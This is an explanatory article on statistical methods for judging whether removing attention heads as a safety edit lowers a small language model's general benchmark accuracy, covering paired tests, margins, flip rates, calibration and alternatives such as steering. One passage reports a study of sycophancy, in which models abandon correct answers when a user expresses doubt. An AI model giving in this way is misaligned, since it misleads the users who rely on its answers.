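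*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "max drop" test for damage that may be confined to one benchmark. For each benchmark, the tester counts the answers that changed from right to wrong (b) and from wrong to right (c), then calculates (b − c)/√(b + c). The test uses the largest of these values. A simulation repeatedly decides the direction of each changed answer by coin toss and records how often the largest value is at least as high as the one observed. This accounts for the tester having picked the worst of several results.

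In simulated data, pooling the questions detected damage best when all the benchmarks declined, and the max drop test detected it best when only one declined. The max drop test is the better choice here because removing a head can severely lower the score on one benchmark without affecting the others.

### The same questions before and after

Suppose that removing some heads changes 1,660 of a model's MMLU answers between right and wrong.

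| | Right after removal | Wrong after removal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 5,981 | 900 | 6,881 |
| Wrong before | 760 | 6,401 | 7,161 |
| Total | 6,741 | 7,301 | 14,042 |

Accuracy falls from 49.0% to 48.0%. The loss is (900 − 760)/14,042, or 1.0 point. A different set of questions would have given a slightly different loss, and the standard error estimates how much it would typically vary:

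standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

With b = 900, c = 760 and n = 14,042, the standard error is 0.29 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured loss, from 0.4 to 1.6 points.

This calculation is paired, meaning it compares the two models question by question. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this because models tend to do badly on the same questions, so pairing cancels much of the variation between questions. If the tester had only the two total scores and treated them as independent, the standard error would be 0.60 and the interval would run from −0.2 to 2.2. The edit might then have done no harm or lowered the score by more than 2 points.

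McNemar's test uses only the 1,660 answers that changed. If the removal does no net harm, each change is equally likely to go either way, so about 830 answers should change from right to wrong, with a standard deviation of about 20. The actual number was 900, which is 3.4 standard deviations higher. Chance would produce a number that high about once in 3,000 attempts, so the loss is almost certainly real.

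Pairing works only if the two runs differ in nothing but the heads. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) scored one unmodified model on GSM8K using two rules for extracting the final number. The same output scored 23.2% with one rule and 56.6% with the other.

An edit that makes a model misread one passage can spoil its answers to several questions at once. Miller recommends treating questions that share material as a cluster when calculating the standard error. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. Most MMLU questions stand alone, but some history questions share a passage.

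### Declaring a margin

McNemar's test checks whether a loss is real, but it doesn't show whether the loss is small enough to accept. In the MMLU example, the interval for the loss is 0.4 to 1.6 points. This is acceptable if the largest tolerable loss is 2 points, because the whole interval is below 2, but not if the limit is 1 point, because the true loss could be as high as 1.6.

Only the upper end of the interval matters here, because a gain in accuracy is no reason to reject an edit. Singh uses a 90% interval, so the risk of accepting an edit whose true loss equals the margin is 5%. In this example, the 90% interval is 0.5 to 1.5, and the verdicts are the same.

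A test that finds no significant loss may still be too small to rule out a large one, though people often treat such a result as evidence of safety. Suppose that removing heads makes eight of 100 answers worse and five better. The measured loss is 3 points, and chance alone would produce a loss at least this large 29% of the time, so the loss is not statistically significant. But the 95% interval runs from a gain of 4 points to a loss of 10.

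A test with 100 questions can't show a 1-point loss, because 1 point is a single question. If one answer gets worse and no others change, McNemar's test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.5. Five answers have to get worse, with none improving, before the p-value drops below 0.05, so the smallest loss that can be significant is 5 points. When many answers change, the detectable loss is larger. For two systems that disagree on a quarter of questions, *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory* (2026) calculates that a paired test can detect a difference of 9.4 points with 108 questions and 2.2 points with 1,985.

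Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 100 out of 100 on number readout both before and after losing five heads, but it could still have a true loss of almost 3 points. A loss of that size could produce the same result 5% of the time.

### How many questions a margin needs

The number of questions needed depends on the margin and the flip rate:

questions needed = 7.85 × flip rate / margin²

Both quantities are fractions here, so 2 points is 0.02. With the 95% interval, this gives an edit with no true loss an 80% chance of passing. (Singh's version uses the 90% interval, which lowers the constant to 6.18. Singh presents it as a test of equivalence in both directions, for which the chance would be only about 60%, but the chance is 80% for non-inferiority.)

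Singh collected 1,707 published comparisons between original and compressed models, most of them quantized (stored with less precise weights). The median flip rate on MMLU was 14%. At that rate, a 2-point margin requires about 2,750 questions and a 1-point margin about 11,000. Singh's own figures are 2,164 and 8,656 because they are based on the 90% interval. Head removal may cause more or fewer flips than compression, so the tester should measure the rate on the edited model.

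The same formula gives the highest flip rate at which each full test can support a margin.

| Test | Questions | Highest flip rate, 2-point margin | Highest flip rate, 1-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 72% | 18% |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 51% | 13% |
| BoolQ | 3,270 | 17% | 4.2% |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 6.0% | 1.5% |

ARC-Challenge has too few questions to support a 1-point margin in practice. Kübler and colleagues reran an unmodified Llama 3.1 8B, sometimes with different software or hardware, and rounding errors alone flipped between 1.3% and 2.8% of its scored answers.

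These figures assume that the true loss is zero. If the true loss is 1 point and the margin is 2, the test has to distinguish values 1 point apart instead of 2, which takes four times as many questions. The edit must also pass all four tests. If it has an 80% chance of passing each one and the results are independent, it has only a 41% chance of passing them all. The developer should therefore plan for a higher chance on each test, which takes more questions.

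A margin set in points can be far too large for a model that scores near chance. The base Llama-3.2-1B scores 32.2 on MMLU, so a two-point loss would remove 28% of its above-chance accuracy, compared with 6% for the base Qwen2.5-1.5B. Limiting the Llama model's loss to 5% of its above-chance accuracy would mean a margin of 0.36 points. Testing for a margin that small would take about 71,000 questions at the example's 11.8% flip rate, five times as many as MMLU contains. The developer would need another test on which the model starts further above chance.

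Some losses are clearly too large to accept, even before doing a paired calculation. Removing the profanity heads from the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B lowered its MMLU score by 4.1 points on average. Even if half of all answers had flipped, the interval for a loss of that size would be 2.9 to 5.3 points, entirely above a 2-point margin.

### Flips

In the MMLU example, the 1.0-point loss is the net result of 900 new errors and 760 new correct answers. The flip rate is 1,660/14,042, or 11.8%. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) introduced flips as a measure of how much a compressed model differs from the original. In its tests on models with 6 to 70 billion parameters, quantization changed average accuracy by at most 2 points but flipped up to 13.6% of answers.

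Right-to-wrong and wrong-to-right changes are nearly equal in number, which is surprising because three of the four options in each question are wrong. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the gap in probability between a model's first and second choices. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the gap averaged 0.72 when the model was right and 0.49 when it was wrong, so a small disturbance is more likely to change a wrong answer. One form of 4-bit quantization changed 12.8% of this model's right answers and 19.9% of its wrong ones. A wrong answer that changes has roughly a one-in-three chance of becoming right.

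Dutta and colleagues argue that a compressed model should behave like the original, so flips count against it even when they cancel out. The same argument applies to a safety edit on every task except the one it targets. A user who relied on the 900 answers that became wrong does not benefit from the 760 others that became right.

However, a limit on flips would be a poor pass-or-fail rule. Kübler and colleagues compared two lower-precision versions of Llama 3.1 8B with similar flip rates, 8.7% and 9.0%. The first showed no loss of accuracy, and the second had a real loss of 0.8 points. Dutta and colleagues describe flips as a warning that may not lead to visible damage. It is most useful to compare an edit's flip rate with the rates from a plain rerun and from removing random heads. A rate of 11.8% is well above the 1.3% to 2.8% that Kübler and colleagues saw in reruns, so an edit with that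 rate changes many answers even if its average loss is small.

Some developers also measure how far the model's probabilities have moved, usually with Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compared KL divergence with total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Across 802 altered copies of 19 models, the share of tokens for which the model's top choice changed was typically 1.05 times the total variation. The same KL divergence, however, corresponded to different numbers of changed choices in different models and texts. Felicio tested removing whole layers but not single heads, and notes that closeness to the original model and accuracy on tasks are separate matters.

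### What multiple-choice tests miss

A model that ranks given options well may still write badly, as the pruned Qwen3-4B did on GSM8K. Dutta and colleagues found a milder version of this in quantized models using MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations that GPT-4 graded out of 10. A 4-bit version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 stayed within about 1 point of the original's MMLU accuracy, but its MT-Bench score fell from 7.43 to 7.02. Its answers followed instructions less often and rambled. The evidence for smaller models is weaker, because the 7-billion-parameter version lost only 0.06 and the 13-billion-parameter version improved by 0.29, which Dutta and colleagues attribute to noise in GPT-4's grading.

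A developer should have the edited model and the intact model answer the same set of at least several hundred ordinary requests, and have graders compare the answers without knowing which model wrote which. The set should include harmless requests that are close in topic to the behaviour the edit suppresses, such as a question about the history of chemical weapons.

The four general tests also use short texts, from a sentence or two to a few paragraphs. They could therefore miss the loss of a head that retrieves details from many pages earlier, even if that head is essential for summarising a contract. To test for this, the developer can place a fact at different depths in documents as long as those the model will handle in use, then ask the model for it.

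A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% probability are right. An edit can lower the top-ranked option's probability from 90% to 50% and still leave it ranked first. This doesn't affect accuracy, but it matters if software passes uncertain answers to a person. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) cites earlier work in which 4-bit quantization lowered models' confidence in the true answer, mainly on questions where they were already unsure. To check an edited model, the developer can group its answers by confidence and compare each group's accuracy with the intact model's.

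Truthfulness needs its own test because a model can store a fact and still repeat a popular myth. TruthfulQA has 817 questions designed to draw out such myths. In 2026, *What abliteration actually costs and why KL won't tell you* reported that a KL divergence check can miss a loss on TruthfulQA. Written answers are better evidence than TruthfulQA's multiple-choice form, because simple tricks with the options can reach about two-thirds accuracy without using the question.

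### Random heads and other methods

For the random-head control, the developer should draw at least 20 random sets with the same number of heads in each layer as the selected set, and run every test with each set removed. If removing the selected set does more damage than removing any of the 20 random sets, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 21, or about 5%.

Comparing the loss with that from removing random heads can guide the search for better heads to remove, but it doesn't show that a loss is acceptable. In the larger Llama 3.1 8B, removing the mathematics heads did no more general damage than removing random ones, but the edited model would still score about a point lower on general benchmarks.

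A fair comparison between head removal and another method requires both to provide the same safety benefit. Suppose removing five heads halves a model's rate of harmful answers. A developer would adjust the strength of the other method until it also halves that rate, then compare the two edited models on the same general questions.

Steering, which leaves the weights unchanged, is the alternative with the most relevant results for small models. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) used steering to stop Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B from abandoning right answers when a user expresses doubt. They trained a probe on each head's output to detect when a model was about to give in, then pushed the outputs of the most informative heads in the opposite direction.

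| Accuracy on TruthfulQA, written answers | Gemma, first answer | Gemma, after user's doubt | Llama, first answer | Llama, after user's doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 52.4 | 42.6 | 51.8 | 37.2 |
| Heads steered | 54.8 | 53.6 | 51.2 | 49.3 |
| Heads pushed in a random direction | 50.0 | 42.7 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 62.8 | 48.1 | 58.5 | 48.2 |

Steering reduced the share of correct answers that the models abandoned from 40.7% to 34.4% in Gemma and from 51.7% to 25.0% in Llama. Its cost was measured only by first-answer accuracy, which rose by 2.4 points in Gemma and fell by 0.6 in Llama. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 164 questions, which would make Llama's loss a single question. With so few questions, a true loss of several points would be easy to miss. Genadi and colleagues also tried steering the feed-forward networks.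 When they did this in four of Llama's layers at once, first-answer accuracy fell from 51.8% to 41.5%.

Telling the models to stay truthful worked nearly as well as steering in Llama and raised first-answer accuracy in both models. An instruction is very easy to try, so it belongs in the comparison, although a user who controls the prompt can remove it.

In the safety studies, fine-tuning caused small losses or even gains on general tests, but those studies retrained the whole model. A developer could instead retrain only a few heads. In Llama-3.2-1B, the query and output matrices of five heads contain about 1.3 million weights, or 0.1% of the model. Retraining them could preserve the useful part of what the heads do, but it requires training examples and could teach the model new mistakes.

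A low-rank edit changes a weight matrix in only a few directions. Zeroing one head in Llama-3.2-1B is such an edit, since it removes up to 64 directions from the layer's output matrix. Removing only one or two should do less damage if the unwanted behaviour depends on only those directions. Published results for tuning a few heads or making low-rank edits don't appear to include the four general tests on a small model at a matched safety benefit, so we don't yet know how much either method lowers general performance.

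A single comparison can easily mislead a developer about which of two methods is better. Singh compared two ways of quantizing models to 4 bits, both of which use a small sample of text to choose their settings. Changing only that sample reversed which method scored higher in 5 of 8 comparisons. Searches for heads also depend on a sample of questions, so the developer should repeat the search with several samples before concluding whether removal or steering lowers benchmark scores less.

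### Who should set the limit

There seems to be no published limit on how far a safety edit may lower general accuracy, although company documents or standards may contain one. Efficiency research has a few limits, which vary widely. Dutta and colleagues describe accuracy differences of up to 2 points as negligible, a threshold that Kübler and colleagues call arbitrary. Singh also uses a 2-point margin. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026), which studies shortening the text that models read and write, counts a fall of 5 points or more as degradation. *Closing the Social-Semantic Gap*, a study of shortened prompts, set its margin in advance at 1 point on a 15-point quality scale. The average score fell from 13.84 to 13.50, which was within the margin.

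Papers rarely state in advance how large a loss would be acceptable. Singh audited 16 claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and none came with such a margin. Ten used only words such as "negligible" or "matches", with no number.

One option is a fixed limit, such as a loss of 2 points on every general test. A fixed limit is easy to check, allows comparisons between developers, and can't be stretched after the results are in. But it ignores what the edit achieves and how far the model scored above chance. A 5-point loss, for example, would be 24% of the above-chance MMLU accuracy of the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B. Kübler and colleagues also object that fixed limits miss real damage, such as the 0.8-point loss in one of their models. That objection applies to using a limit to detect damage, not to using one to decide whether a known loss is small enough to accept.

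Another option is to weigh the loss against the harm prevented, which a fixed limit on the loss doesn't do. Suppose a model answers a million questions a month, and an edit prevents 200 harmful answers but lowers accuracy by 1 percentage point, adding about 10,000 wrong answers. The edit would be worth making if the harmful answers helped people make weapons and the wrong ones were about film trivia, but not if the harmful answers were mild swearing and the wrong ones were about medicine doses.

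Estimates of harm are uncertain, and a developer who wants to release the model can choose favourable ones. The measured safety benefit may also be false. Removing an attention head that the model uses to answer multiple-choice questions lowers the model's score on hazardous biology to chance, probably without removing the knowledge. A developer following a rule that allows larger losses for larger benefits would then accept a collapse in the MMLU score for little or no gain in safety.

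The limit could also be based on the tasks the model will do in use. *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026) tests compressed models, including versions of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3, on a company's production tasks in English and other languages. One version compressed by half lost 0.7 points in English and 2.7 in the other languages on a task involving website cues. The gap wasn't statistically significant after correction for 40 comparisons (p = 0.068), but English-only tests such as the usual versions of MMLU and HellaSwag couldn't have revealed it. Dutta and colleagues accept that accuracy may be enough when the test closely matches the model's actual task.

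Testing on deployment tasks has drawbacks too. In-house test sets are often small, and outsiders can't check them. The approach also fails when the developer doesn't know what the model will be used for, which is normal for small models whose weights anyone can download.

For a model with one known job, that job should determine the margins, and a fixed limit on the general tests can catch a collapse elsewhere. A developer who releases weights publicly has to rely more on the fixed limit. If several edits pass, it makes sense to choose between them by how much harm they prevent. Preventing harm could also justify an edit that fails, provided the developer publishes the failed result and has confirmed the safety benefit with written answers.
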